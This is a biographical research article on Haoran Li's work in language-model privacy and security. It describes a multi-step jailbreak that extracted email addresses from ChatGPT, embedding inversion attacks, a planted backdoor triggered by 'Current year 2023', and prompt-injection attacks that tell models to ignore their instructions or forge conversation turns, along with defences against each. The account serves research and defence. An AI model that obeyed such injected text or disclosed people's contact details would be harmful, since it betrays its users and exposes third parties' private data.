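# Haoran Li: Research on Privacy and Security in Language Models

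## Career, research group and collaborators

Haoran Li (李浩然) is a computer scientist who studies how language models leak personal information and how to prevent it. Li earned a bachelor's degree at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST), then a doctorate there under Yangqiu Song. Li is best known for a 2023 study that extracted personal data from ChatGPT. ChatGPT runs on a large language model (LLM), a neural network that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next, which enables it to answer questions and write.

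Li's first papers on language models measure the personal information the models reveal, and later ones develop defences. Since 2024, Li and several colleagues have also worked on judging privacy by social context and by law, whereas earlier research mostly looked for names, phone numbers and similar strings.

### Education and posts

Li entered HKUST in 2016 and graduated in 2020 with a BSc in computer science, on a track that combines it with mathematics. Li's CV lists an exchange semester at the University of Waterloo in Canada in early 2019. For the final-year project, Li worked with Xuanchi Ren, Zijian Huang and Qifeng Chen on generating dance videos from music, and the team presented the result at the ACM International Conference on Multimedia in 2020.

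Li's PhD ran from autumn 2020 to autumn 2024, according to Song's staff page, which lists the thesis as *Enhancing Trustworthiness in Large Language Models: Perspectives on Privacy and Safety*. Li's homepage gives the date of the degree as 31 January 2025. From April to August 2022, Li was a research intern at the AI lab of ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, tuning language models to solve mathematical word problems for a school tutoring product. From July to November 2024, Li worked in the LLM alignment team of MiniMax, a Chinese AI developer, on making its models resist prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in the material it processes.

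After the doctorate, Li stayed at HKUST as a postdoctoral researcher, again under Song. In 2025, Li won a Jockey Club STEM Early Career Research Fellowship for Translation and Application, which the Hong Kong Jockey Club Charities Trust funds.

Li's present position is less clear. The homepage, which Li last updated on 16 May 2025, still lists the HKUST postdoc. *ContextLens* (2026), a paper by Li, Chen and colleagues on checking described situations against privacy and AI law, was published in April and lists Li's first affiliation as Beihang University in Beijing, with HKUST second. But *SkillRevise* (2026), from June, includes Li's HKUST email address and lists no Beihang affiliation for any author. In the current version of *GSPR*, by Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025), a paper on safety filters due at a 2026 conference, Li's affiliations are HKUST and MODEIO.AI, and the acknowledgements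 list Li as a JC STEM Early Career Research Fellow. Song and two of the group's doctoral students share the MODEIO.AI affiliation, which the paper does not explain. The only *GSPR* author affiliated with Beihang is Hao Peng, with whom Li has written since 2021.

The Beihang affiliation is documented, but none of these papers gives Li's job title there, so it could be a faculty post or something looser. The fellowship in Hong Kong seems to have continued alongside it.

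### Song's group and the route into privacy

Song is an associate professor of computer science at HKUST and co-director of a joint laboratory with WeBank, a Chinese online bank. Song's research group, KnowComp, became known for its work on knowledge graphs, which store facts as triples of two things and the relation between them, such as (Paris, capital of, France), so that a program can look facts up and chain them together. One of the group's graphs, ASER, records everyday activities, states and events and the relations between them. Song describes the aim for 2016 to 2026 as getting machines to understand human language by extracting knowledge from existing sources and reasoning over it.

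Song says the group has to care about privacy, security and fairness once its methods are used in real applications. For example, a hospital and an insurer might each hold a knowledge graph about overlapping groups of people. Each graph would be more useful if it could draw on the other, but neither organisation is allowed to hand over its records.

Li's first privacy paper, *Differentially Private Federated Knowledge Graphs Embedding* (2021), addresses this situation. Peng and Li were joint first authors, and Song, Vincent Zheng and Jianxin Li were co-authors. In federated learning, several data owners train models together while each keeps its raw data to itself and shares only computed results. Here the owners compute embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the items in a graph. In one common scheme, the numbers for "Paris" plus the numbers for "capital of" should roughly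 equal the numbers for "France", so a program can guess a missing fact by arithmetic.

The framework in the 2021 paper, FKGE, is decentralised. Pairs of graph owners exchange embeddings directly, without a central server, and the owners need not all work at the same time. The exchange still carries a risk, because an embedding depends on the private facts used to make it. This is why the title also refers to differential privacy (DP), a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change the result of a computation. If the limit is tight, someone studying the result can learn little about whether a given record was in the data.

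Li moved from graphs to dialogue systems with *FedAssistant* (2022), on which Ying Su was joint first author. It applied federated learning so that several owners of conversations could train a system together without pooling their data. In the same year Li, Song and Lixin Fan published a study of what can be learned about a chatbot's users from its internal numbers. As in the earlier work, the concern was that numbers that look meaningless to a human reader may still contain the private information they were computed from. Others in the group continued to work on graphs. Qi Hu, who began a PhD in the same term as Li, wrote a thesis on privacy-preserving learning from graph data. Li was second author on Hu's 2024 paper about protecting neural graph databases, which use embeddings to answer queries when the stored graph is incomplete.

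The talks on Song's page show how the group's privacy work changed over five years. The topic was the federated graph paper in 2021 and privacy attacks on LLMs in the summer of 2023. By December 2024 Song was speaking about "AI Privacy & Safety Compliance", and in 2026 about trustworthy AI "through the Lens of Compliance". Song now lists compliance with laws, company rules and social norms among the group's main topics, under "harness engineering", which means improving the system around a model that acts as an agent.

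Li's work also extends beyond privacy and security. *SkillRevise*, on which Li is the second-to-last author, is about improving the written procedures, or "skills", that tell an AI agent how to do a task. The method runs an agent with a draft skill, diagnoses what failed, edits the draft and keeps the version that performs best. On the SkillsBench benchmark, it raised GPT-5.5's success rate from 36.05% without any skill to 61.63%.

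### Collaborators

In this field, the first author has usually done most of the work, an asterisk marks people who contributed equally, and the last author is normally the senior researcher. Song is the last author on most of Li's papers and by far the most frequent co-author, with two dozen joint papers at computational linguistics venues alone.

Dadi Guo, then at Peking University, was joint first author with Li on the 2023 ChatGPT study. The two shared first authorship with Donghao Li on PrivLM-Bench, a 2024 benchmark that measures how much private data language models leak. They were also joint first authors on a paper about transferring specialised knowledge between models through synthetic data. Guo has since led a study of how reasoning models fail at mathematical proofs, which Li co-authored.

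Wei Fan joined the group as a doctoral student in autumn 2023 and also worked on the ChatGPT study. Fan has contributed more to the legal work, as first author of *GoldCoin*, which won an Outstanding Paper Award at the EMNLP conference in 2024, and as joint first author with Li of *Privacy Checklist* (2025). Li was not the sole or main author of *GoldCoin*, though it is often listed among Li's best-known papers.

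Yulin Chen, at the National University of Singapore, is Li's main collaborator on security. They were joint first authors of a paper on removing backdoors, which are behaviours planted in a model that appear only when the input contains a secret trigger. On the prompt injection papers that followed, Chen is first author, Li second and Bryan Hooi last. Chen and Li have co-authored at least a dozen papers.

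Wenbin Hu and Huihao Jing both started their doctorates in spring 2025, and both were joint first authors with Li on PrivaCI-Bench, a benchmark for privacy judgements under the law. Each has since led projects with Li as a co-author. Hu trained models to reason about legal compliance and compiled a dataset of more than 100,000 real cases, while Jing works on the safety of LLM agents, models that can call tools and act on a user's behalf. On a personal website, Jing lists Li and Song as advisors. By 2025, Li was helping to supervise the group's privacy research as well as carrying it out, and Li is now a middle author on many papers by younger colleagues.

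No single database gives a reliable count of Li's publications, partly because the name is common. In August 2024 dblp, a computer science bibliography, listed ten numbered researchers called Haoran Li and had filed many of this Li's papers under a namesake at Peking University. The merged record began in 2015, a year before Li started a first degree. The older papers in that record also have Song as a co-author, which helps explain the mix-up. Other listings omit some of Li's papers, including the ChatGPT study.

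### What can leak, and to whom

Following one piece of information through a language model helps show what Li's papers are about. Somebody selling a bicycle on a neighbourhood forum might sign the post with a full name and mobile number. Together, these are personally identifiable information (PII), data that points to a particular person. A developer's software might later copy the forum, along with millions of other pages, into a training set.

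Training adjusts the model's parameters so that, given the words x₁ to xₜ₋₁, the model assigns a high probability p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) to the word that came next. Training on most text produces general skill at language, but the model also memorises some passages, especially those that recur in the data. It assigns their exact continuation such a high probability that it can reproduce them. Two years after the sale, a stranger types the seller's name and "mobile number" into a chatbot, and it returns the real number. Deleting the forum post no longer helps, because the number can be recovered from the parameters.

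A model in use can also leak information it hasn't memorised. While it processes a message, it represents the text as lists of numbers called hidden states. A sentence embedding is a related list that represents the meaning of a whole sentence. Companies store sentence embeddings in bulk because a program can quickly find sentences with similar meanings by comparing the numbers. If the bicycle seller writes to a clinic's chatbot about a diagnosis, the clinic's database might hold only the embedding of that message. The seller's privacy then depends on how much of the message somebody can work out from the numbers.

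The two leaks require attackers with different access. The stranger using the chatbot has only black-box access, meaning they can send inputs and read outputs. An attacker who wants to recover a diagnosis from an embedding must first obtain the embedding, for example through a breach or by running the service that stores it.

*Privacy in Large Language Models: Attacks, Defenses and Future Directions*, an October 2023 survey by Li, Chen, Jinglong Luo and five co-authors, sorts attacks by what the attacker must be able to do, and then reviews the defences. Sorting attacks this way rather than by technique helps someone who runs a service set aside those that need access no outsider has. Li's own papers cover a wide range of attackers. The attacks in the ChatGPT study need only black-box access, those on hidden states and embeddings require the attacker to have obtained these numbers, and the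 backdoor paper concerns someone who can tamper with a model's training.

The survey appeared less than a year after ChatGPT's release, and later writers have argued that the field it describes was too narrow. According to Northeastern University's *Five ways LLMs expose your personal data* (2025), Tianshi Li, a professor there, reviewed more than 1,300 conference papers on LLMs and privacy and found that 92% dealt with memorisation and leakage. Tianshi Li thinks that share is far too large, because models can now gather scattered facts about a person, infer new ones and act as agents. Yuntao Du, Zitao Li and colleagues also argue, in *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025), that researchers have concentrated on risks from training and given less attention to threats that arise after deployment.

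The criticism fits Haoran Li's early work only in part. Memorised data is central to the ChatGPT study, but the papers on hidden states and embeddings concern messages that people send to a system in use, and PrivLM-Bench was built around the complaint that evaluations neglected this kind of data. Li's work on agents came later, with *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (2026), a survey that Jing led with Li and Song as the last two authors. It classifies failures by where separation first breaks down: between the agent and its user, its tools, its execution channels or other agents, or between the whole system and its environment. While the 2023 survey started from an attacker's capabilities, this one starts from the system's internal boundaries, because an agent that reads a hostile web page can pass the damage on to its tools without the attacker touching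 the model.

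## What language models reveal about people

Three of Li's studies, from 2022 and 2023, measure how much personal information an attacker can get from hidden states, sentence embeddings and ChatGPT's replies.

### Personal traits in hidden states

*You Don't Know My Favorite Color* (Li, Song and Fan, 2022) tested whether a speaker's traits can be inferred from the hidden states of a chatbot based on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. The researchers trained the chatbot on PersonaChat, a public dataset in which pairs of people chat while playing assigned characters, each described by a few short statements such as "I am a vegan". They matched 32,147 messages to the statements those messages express, which gave 4,332 possible traits.

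The attacker sees the hidden state that the chatbot computes at the end of each message. They cannot inspect the chatbot's parameters, but they can feed it conversations from speakers whose traits they already know and collect the hidden states. They then train a small classifier, a two-layer neural network, to predict a speaker's trait from the hidden state.

The classifier picked the right trait for 37.59% of test messages, whereas always guessing the most common trait would be right for 0.72%. A labelled message usually expresses its trait fairly openly, so the result mostly shows that hidden states preserve what a speaker has said. It is weaker evidence that they reveal things the speaker withheld.

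Li and colleagues then changed the chatbot's training so that an attacker would find less. The defender trains a stand-in attacker alongside the chatbot and adds two terms to the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small. Write f(u) for the hidden state of a message u, s for the speaker's true trait, C for the number of traits, and A(k | f(u)) for the probability that the stand-in gives to trait k. One term measures how far the stand-in's probabilities are from an equal 1/C for every trait:

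L_KL = −(1/C) Σₖ log(C · A(k | f(u)))

This is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the stand-in assigns every trait the same probability. The paper drops the logarithm for optimisation. As printed, that version could not affect training, because the probabilities always add up to 1 and the term becomes a constant. The KL term did change the results, so the code presumably uses some other form.

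The other term targets mutual information (MI), which measures how much the hidden state tells an observer about the trait. Mutual information is hard to compute directly, so the researchers set up a contest instead:

min over the chatbot, max over the stand-in: E[log A(s | f(u))]

Here E is the average over messages. The stand-in adjusts to give the true trait a high probability, while the chatbot adjusts its hidden states to push that probability down. The full loss is

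L = L_LM + 10 · L_KL + L_MI

where L_LM is the ordinary loss for predicting the next word and L_MI represents the contest.

After this training, the attacker's accuracy was 0.53%. Training with the MI term alone gave the same accuracy, while the KL term alone left it at 14.43%. Adding the KL term to the MI term made the wrong answers somewhat more varied. The attacker named a single trait for 99.84% of messages with the MI term alone and for 81.87% with both terms. With both terms, that trait was "My favorite color is blue", presumably the source of the paper's title.

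Li and colleagues report almost no loss of quality. Automatic measures of the replies barely changed, but perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts real text, rose by a third, from 14.8 to 19.7. The protection was weaker for broad categories. The researchers grouped the traits into eight clusters, such as food, pets and jobs, and trained the attacker on three that the defender had never seen. Accuracy fell from 72.37% to 30.26%, but always guessing the most common cluster would score 22.67%, so the hidden states still held some usable information. The attacker had the same design as the defender's stand-in, and a different or larger attacker might do better.

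### Rebuilding sentences from embeddings

A classifier can only choose from a predefined list of traits. *Sentence Embedding Leaks More Information than You Expect* (Li, Xu and Song, 2023) removed that limit with a generative embedding inversion attack (GEIA), which writes out a whole sentence from its embedding. Earlier attacks, which Congzheng Song and Ananth Raghunathan introduced in 2020, recovered only an unordered set of words, which cannot distinguish "Alice likes Bob" from "Bob likes Alice" even when every word is correct.

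GEIA's attacker holds the embedding f(x) of an unknown sentence x. They can run their own text through the same embedding model, and they have a collection of sentences similar to the target. They embed every sentence in the collection and train a decoder, a model that writes text one word at a time, to reverse the step. The decoder is a GPT-2 with 345 million parameters. Normally it would convert each word into a list of numbers and process the lists in order. GEIA puts the embedding in the first position, as though it were the first word, after resizing it if necessary. For a sentence of words w₀, w₁, w₂ and so on, the training loss is

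L(x) = −Σᵢ log Pr(wᵢ | f(x), w₀, …, wᵢ₋₁)

The loss is small when the decoder assigns each correct word a high probability, given the embedding and the words before it. In an attack, the decoder starts from the embedding alone and generates words until it produces an end marker. Training took about seven hours on two consumer graphics cards.

The researchers attacked five embedding models: Sentence-RoBERTa, SimCSE-BERT, SimCSE-RoBERTa, Sentence-T5 and MPNet. In one PersonaChat message, a speaker mentioned loving plants and hiking and being an environmental activist. GEIA produced "I am an environmentalist also. I love plants and have a love for hiking" from the Sentence-T5 embedding. It produced a looser version from the Sentence-RoBERTa embedding, "You are a trees gal too! I love nature and green spaces." The older methods returned little beyond words such as "i", "a" and "to".

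Li and colleagues measured word overlap with F1, which combines the share of output words that are correct with the share of original words the attack recovers. On PersonaChat, GEIA scored 53 to 63 out of 100, compared with 36 to 41 for multi-set prediction, generally the better of the two older methods. They also counted recovered named entities, such as people and places, which matter more for privacy. GEIA recovered 28% to 56% of those in PersonaChat and 15% to 18% in QNLI, a dataset that draws on Wikipedia, while the older methods always recovered less than 3%. GEIA reproduced about one in ten PersonaChat sentences word for word, but at most 1% of QNLI sentences.

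Tragoudaras, Aslanidis and colleagues independently reran the experiments in *Information Leakage of Sentence Embeddings via Generative Embedding Inversion Attacks* (2025). Their GEIA scores were close to the originals, but the older attacks did much better than Li's team had reported. Multi-set prediction, one of the older attacks, scored 50 to 57 on PersonaChat and beat GEIA by about two points on QNLI. GEIA still recovered more named entities, between 12% and 51%, while the older methods recovered less than 3%. The original comparison therefore overstated GEIA's lead on words in general, but not on named entities, the words most likely to identify someone.

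The attack's success also depends heavily on the text. On MultiWOZ, a dataset of conversations about tasks such as booking a hotel, GEIA's F1 was 82, probably because such requests follow set phrases. On SST-2, a much smaller dataset, its F1 was 18, well below the 33 for multi-set prediction.

Later attacks are far more precise. Morris and colleagues published Vec2Text later in 2023, and *ctELM* (2026), a paper on embeddings of clinical trials, describes it as building on GEIA. Vec2Text makes a first guess at the text, then several times embeds the guess, compares the result with the target embedding and corrects the text. In its best setting, it recovered 92% of 32-token passages exactly (tokens are words or pieces of words).

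In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) tested Vec2Text on commercial embedding models, using texts of 60 to 80 characters. Ignoring capitalization and spacing, they recovered 47.4% of health-related texts exactly from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and 31.6% from Mistral's mistral-embed, compared with 24.5% and 18.5% of general instructions. The health texts were questions and requests to a chatbot, not patient records, and stock openings such as "What are the symptoms of" may have made them easier to recover. Elaasar and Lopes warn against extending the result to clinical notes.

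Attackers also need less preparation now. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) describes ALGEN, a 2025 method that works with a small number of leaked embeddings, and Zero2Text, a 2026 method that needs no training and no leaked pairs of texts and embeddings. Both still require query access to the embedding model.

### Contact details from ChatGPT

In *Multi-step Jailbreaking Privacy Attacks on ChatGPT*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT for the contact details of named people and checked the replies. They had only black-box access and used the March 2023 version, which OpenAI had already trained to decline harmful requests.

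The researchers could not see ChatGPT's training data, so they chose contact details that it probably contained. They took 88 frequent addresses ending in @enron.com, 100 infrequent addresses at other domains, and 300 phone numbers from the Enron corpus, a public collection of about half a million emails from an American energy company. They also took 50 email addresses and 50 phone numbers of computer science professors from university web pages.

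A staged conversation got past many of the model's refusals. In the strongest version, the researchers collected five replies per person and kept the most common answer. They also sent plain requests to the New Bing, Microsoft's search engine with an OpenAI model built in. The table shows how many answers were fully correct.

| Target | ChatGPT, direct request | ChatGPT, strongest method | New Bing, direct request |
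|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent Enron addresses | 0 of 88 | 52 of 88 (59%) | 17 of 20 |
| Infrequent addresses | 0 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 3 of 20 |
| Faculty addresses | 0 of 50 | 2 of 50 | 47 of 50 |
| Faculty phone numbers | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 24 of 50 |
| Enron phone numbers | 0 of 300 | 0 of 300 | not tested |

Li and colleagues write that previous attacks "cannot extract any personal information from ChatGPT", but their own results contradict this. Direct requests for frequent Enron addresses produced no correct answers when only one reply per person was counted. Across five replies to the same request, the correct address appeared for 7 of the 88 people in that group (7.95%). Someone who repeated the question would sometimes have got the address, though without knowing which reply to trust.

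No answer gave a full phone number correctly. A few got at least six consecutive digits right, usually the area code and the next three digits, which people at the same institution often share.

### Guessing or memorising

The 52 Enron addresses are weaker evidence that ChatGPT had memorised personal data than they appear, because frequent Enron addresses mostly follow a fixed pattern, firstname.lastname@enron.com. A person or a language model can use the pattern and a name to write the address without ever having seen it.

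Li and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations section that success with such addresses does not necessarily mean the model memorised them, yet their results section lists memorisation as its first finding. One co-author, Jie Huang, had already encountered the problem. Huang, Shao and Chang (2022) left @enron.com addresses out of *Are Large Pre-Trained Language Models Leaking Your Personal Information?* because the pattern "makes the analysis meaningless". *Quantifying Association Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2023) also leaves them out.

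Huang and colleagues tested GPT-Neo, an open model whose training data included the Enron emails, on 3,238 other addresses. When they gave the largest version five examples from the right domain, it predicted 37% of the addresses correctly. A simple rule for combining names predicted 47% correctly.

The ChatGPT study cannot show whether the model memorised email addresses or guessed them from a standard form, because the frequent addresses it tested were also the predictable ones. High accuracy on those addresses could come from repeated exposure in training or from their regular form. Asking for the addresses of invented Enron employees would have helped, since a model that produced the standard form just as readily for them would clearly be guessing.

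An appendix gives better evidence of memorisation. The researchers asked ChatGPT for the text of 50 Enron emails, and although most attempts failed, it reproduced one long message about planning a business trip word for word. No naming rule could produce that message, so the model had memorised at least part of the corpus. It remains unknown how many of the 52 addresses it had memorised.

Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, tackled the problem by measuring how much of the answer a prompt already contains. For a prompt p and a target s, the basic measure is

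c(s, p) = length of the longest string that s and p share ÷ length of s

A prompt that includes the name Anna Berg, for example, already contains most of the part before the @ in anna.berg@gmail.com. The researchers tested models with up to 13 billion parameters in 32 languages, giving each model the 100 tokens that came before an address in its training data. The largest model completed about 1% of addresses, with an average overlap of 0.90 between the prompt and the address. In cases with an overlap below 0.5, recovery was close to zero. The researchers conclude that earlier studies substantially overestimated the risk.

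Other experiments find memorised data even when the prompt contains no name. In *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026), researchers gave GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, a blank email header 5,000 times. On average over three runs, the replies contained 374 different addresses from the Enron emails in its training data. Some may be lucky guesses, because a model that has learned Enron's address pattern could produce real addresses by combining common names. Luo and colleagues ran a similar test and found 140 real addresses in the largest model's output, a rate of 0.29%, which they call negligible. Whether it is negligible depends on the attacker, who can easily generate more text and may not care whose address comes out.

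*Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling* (2026) tests whether lucky guesses could explain the addresses a model recovers. The researchers took a model that fills gaps in text, gave it additional training on some of the Enron emails, and tested it on those emails and on others left out of its training. Depending on which part of the text they hid, the model recovered 1.95% to 6.33% of the addresses in the emails it had trained on but at most 0.12% of those in the others, a gap too large to be chance. However, a model probably memorizes more from additional training on a small collection than from training on the whole web, so these rates may not apply to commercial chatbots.

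### When the model can search

Memorisation matters much less once a model can search the web. The New Bing answered plain requests with the right email address for 47 of 50 professors, while ChatGPT gave the right address for 2. Li and colleagues suspect the search engine accounts for most of the difference, because the New Bing suggested much the same websites as ordinary Bing. One professor had written "[at]" instead of the @ sign to stop programs from harvesting the address, but the New Bing converted it to its normal form when asked. The researchers could also get lists of people by giving only a domain. All 21 Enron addresses and 14 of 21 university addresses obtained this way were correct.

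These details were already public, but the New Bing made them easier to collect. A spammer no longer has to find and read each page, and the system can combine scattered facts into a profile of one person. Taking down a web page can stop a model from finding someone's details online, but removing those details from the training data does not.

Radar Digital's *Gemini and ChatGPT disclose engineer's personal phone number*, from November 2026, reports that the two chatbots gave out a Spanish engineer's personal number as the contact for pharmacies and other businesses. The engineer received at least eight misdirected contacts in three months. Experts are still investigating the cause, and the reply alone does not show whether a chatbot memorised a number, found it on a web page or guessed wrongly.

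## Defences: private training, backdoor removal, injected instructions and safety filters

Li's first defence for a language model was the 2022 change to a chatbot's training, which hid speakers' traits from one type of classifier. Later work covers private training data, backdoors, injected instructions and unsafe text. Most of these defences do well against known attacks, but few of the experiments include an attacker who knows the defence and tries to get around it.

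### What differential privacy protects

Developers often take a model trained on public text and fine-tune it, which means training it further, on private records. Differential privacy (DP), which Li had already used for knowledge graphs, puts a number on how well training protects those records. Suppose D and D′ are datasets that differ in a single record, and M is a training procedure that includes some randomness. The procedure satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set O of possible results,

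Pr[M(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ O] + δ

A small ε means training is almost as likely to produce a given model without a person's record as with it. If δ is zero and ε is 0.1, including the record can make a result at most 1.11 times as likely. If ε is 8, the limit is almost 3,000 times. δ is normally tiny and allows rare exceptions to the limit. To stay within the limit, training software caps how much each example can change the model's parameters and adds random noise to the updates.

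*PrivLM-Bench* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023; ACL 2024) argues that developers should not rely on ε alone to show that a model is private. Researchers use several versions of differential privacy, and the same ε means different things in each. The definition also assumes an attacker who can manipulate the whole dataset, so it may overstate what a realistic attacker would learn. A reported ε usually covers only the fine-tuning data, not the messages people later send to the model.

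The benchmark therefore attacks the models directly. The researchers fine-tuned several models with and without DP, using ε = 8 and δ = 0.00001. Their attacker can query a model, read its replies and hidden states, and use other text that resembles the private data. They ran three attacks:

- **Data extraction.** The researchers planted invented secrets in the training data and measured how strongly the model favoured them over similar alternatives.
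- **Membership inference.** The attacker guesses whether a given text was in the training data.
- **Embedding inversion.** The attacker reconstructs messages sent to the finished model, using generative attacks such as GEIA.

The table shows results for two models on QNLI, here a task with two possible answers. A membership inference score of 50 is no better than guessing.

| Model | Task accuracy | Membership inference (AUC) | Embedding inversion (F1) |
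|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large, no DP | 93.4% | 61.1 | 20.5 |
| RoBERTa-large, DP | 84.3% | 50.2 | 22.1 |
| GPT-2 XL, no DP | 83.0% | 82.4 | 32.9 |
| GPT-2 XL, DP | 55.6% | 53.3 | 33.3 |

DP reduced membership inference almost to guessing. For GPT-2 XL, this may be partly because the model learned little, since its accuracy also fell close to chance. RoBERTa-large is better evidence for DP because it remained useful. Membership inference also failed against BERT models trained without DP, so a model can withstand this attack without formal protection. DP also made the planted secrets harder to extract, though under full fine-tuning their exposure still rose when the researchers repeated them more often.

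Embedding inversion worked about equally well with and without DP. DP adds noise during training, but the model computes its hidden states directly from the messages users send afterwards. A clinic could train its chatbot with a very small ε and still expose patients' messages to anyone who obtained the hidden states.

The DP guarantee holds even if the attacker knows how the training works, provided the developers implemented it correctly. Li and colleagues used existing attacks in the benchmark and did not design new ones against DP. They conclude that current attacks are much weaker than those DP guards against, and they suggest relaxing the worst-case assumption to make models more useful. That would preserve accuracy but leave the models more exposed if attacks improve.

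### Removing a backdoor without its trigger

A 2024 Anthropic study found that ordinary safety training does not remove backdoors, so a secret trigger still activates them. *Simulate and Eliminate* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024; published at the AAAI conference in 2025) introduced SANDE, a method for removing backdoors that requires neither the trigger nor a clean copy of the model.

In the main experiments, putting the phrase "Current year 2023" in a question made the model start its answer with "You are stupid". If the defenders knew this trigger, they could add it to ordinary questions and train the model to answer them properly anyway. For a question x, a trigger t and a good answer y, the loss is

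L_OSFT = −Σ log Pr(y | x, t)

The researchers call this overwrite supervised fine-tuning (OSFT). A more obvious approach, training the model to avoid the whole bad output, would also make it unlearn any good answer that follows the insult.

When the trigger is unknown, SANDE creates a substitute for it in two steps:

1. **Simulate.** The defenders freeze the model and place a set of adjustable numbers p, which the paper calls a parrot prompt, in front of each question. They tune these numbers until the model produces the bad response r, using the loss L_PP = −Σ log Pr(r | p, x).
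2. **Eliminate.** They freeze the parrot prompt and use OSFT to train the model to give the good answer y even when p is present.

The parrot prompt is not guaranteed to resemble the real trigger, but in the experiments, training the model to ignore the parrot prompt also made it ignore the trigger.

The defenders must have seen at least part of the bad response. Even SANDE-P, the version the paper describes as removal "without any information", needs a fragment of it, which the defenders would have to find by inspection or with a detection tool. The tests used the first token as this fragment.

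The researchers planted backdoors in Llama 2 and Qwen1.5, open models from Meta and Alibaba, by poisoning 5% of the fine-tuning examples. Before treatment, the trigger worked almost every time. When the defenders used data from the same source as the original fine-tuning, SANDE reduced the trigger's success rate to 0.34% or less and SANDE-P to 0.13% or less. Further training on clean examples alone left the success rate at 94.88% or more. Another method, Fine-mixing, reduced it to zero but requires a clean copy of the model.

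SANDE made the models somewhat worse at other tasks. Scores on MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects, fell by 0.2 to 2.8 points with SANDE and by 2.1 to 4.5 with SANDE-P. On a set of difficult school science questions, the largest losses were 5.4 and 6.8 points respectively. OSFT with the real trigger lowered scores by less than two points on every test, so the imperfect substitute for the trigger probably caused much of the loss.

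SANDE assumes that an attacker can add poisoned examples to the training data but cannot interfere with the repair. It also assumes that the bad response comes at the start of the answer, but an attacker could place it later. The method worked when one trigger could produce several different insults. The main experiments do not include an attacker who knows about SANDE and designs a backdoor to survive it. Such an attacker might plant several triggers, a case that Li and colleagues leave for future work.

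### Repeating the real instruction

A language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as one stream of text, so it can mistake a sentence on a web page for a request from its user. Li has developed three defences against this problem with Yulin Chen, and also worked on it at MiniMax. Li and Chen are credited as equal contributors on the two 2025 papers.

All three defences mainly assume an attacker who can change the material but not the developer's instructions or the model. The researchers tested them with the same five types of attack. The simplest only adds an instruction to the document. Others add text telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions, or a fake answer that makes the original task look finished. An attack succeeds if the reply contains what the attacker asked for.

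Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Defense Against Prompt Injection Attack by Leveraging Attack Techniques*, start from the observation that attackers and defenders want similar things. Both want the model to ignore one instruction and follow another. The defence, which appeared at ACL 2025, therefore borrows the attackers' wording and uses it to introduce the user's real instruction. If I is that instruction, D the document, P the injected text and S the borrowed wording, or "shield prompt", the model receives

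I + D + P + S + I

The strongest version imitates a conversation. After the document, the software inserts a message in the assistant's name that reports an attack and asks the user to confirm the instruction, then a reply in the user's name that repeats the instruction. It inserts both messages whether or not there is an attack.

On three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, injected instructions in retrieved documents succeeded between 10.55% and 100% of the time without a defence. With the strongest version of the new defence, they succeeded at most 0.30% of the time. An older defence called the sandwich, which restates the instruction after the document without a shield prompt, allowed success rates of up to 49.55%. The new defence raised accuracy on clean documents by 0.8 to 3.4 points. It was weaker when the attacker was also the user of the application, with attacks succeeding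 up to 11.53% of the time.

Chen and colleagues also tested attackers with more knowledge. An attacker who knows the format that separates the user's messages from the assistant's can forge part of the conversation. This worked at least 98% of the time without a defence and between 1.92% and 16.82% of the time with the strongest version of the defence. Attacks that use the model's internal calculations to search for effective wording succeeded about 10% of the time on Llama 3. However, the main experiments do not include an attacker who knows the shield prompt and writes text to counter it.

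### Cleaning the document

Another option is to remove the injected text before the model reads it. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Be Detected and Removed?*, found that existing detectors often missed such text. Llama Guard 3, Meta's safety filter, identified at most 39.11% of the altered documents in any test. The researchers trained their own detectors on documents with a plain instruction inserted at the start, middle or end. The best one, based on the small model DeBERTa, identified an average of 99.12%.

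The false alarm rate depended on the documents used to train the detector. A DeBERTa detector trained on passages from SQuAD, a question-answering dataset, flagged no clean passages from SQuAD but 12.44% of those from TriviaQA, whose text is less fluent. A detector trained on TriviaQA flagged only 0.44% of clean SQuAD passages.

The researchers tried two ways to remove an injected instruction once it was detected. The first splits the document into sentences, runs the detector on each and deletes those it flags. With a detector based on Qwen2-1.5B, this removed 94.66% to 98.88% of the instructions. The second trains a model to copy out the injected instruction and then deletes the matching text. It removed at least 94.66% of instructions at the end of a document, where attacks work best, but as few as 42.33% in the middle. Neither method noticeably reduced accuracy on clean documents, which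 suggests that false alarms rarely deleted important text.

The complete filter, also published at ACL 2025, was weaker against fake answers, which were not in its training data. The tests used standard attacks. The main experiments did not include an attacker who knows the detector and rewords an instruction until the detector accepts it as ordinary prose.

### Naming the instruction behind each answer

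*Robustness via Referencing* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) lets the model answer the injected instruction, then discards that answer. The idea came from successful attacks in which the model's output identified the instruction it was following. The paper appeared in Findings of ACL 2026.

The software first puts the user's instruction on line L1 and splits the document into further lines of up to 32 words, each with its own tag. It then tells the model to repeat every instruction it finds, with its tag and answer. Finally, it keeps only the answer tagged L1 and removes the tag and the repeated instruction.

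In an example adapted from the paper, a user asks for a clearer version of a sentence about a freelancer's rate and the scope of a project. Somebody has added a question about the capital of France to the sentence. The user's instruction is on L1 and the altered sentence is on L2. If the model follows the format, its response has two parts:

| Tag | Instruction named | Answer | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|
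| L1 | Make the sentence clearer | "Please tell me if you have questions about my rate or want to change the project's scope." | Keeps it |
| L2 | Name the capital of France | "Paris." | Deletes it |

The model obeys the extra instruction, but the filter deletes that answer, so the user sees only the rewritten sentence. An AI agent that can send emails or run programs would have to wait for the filter before acting, because deleting the text afterwards would not undo an action.

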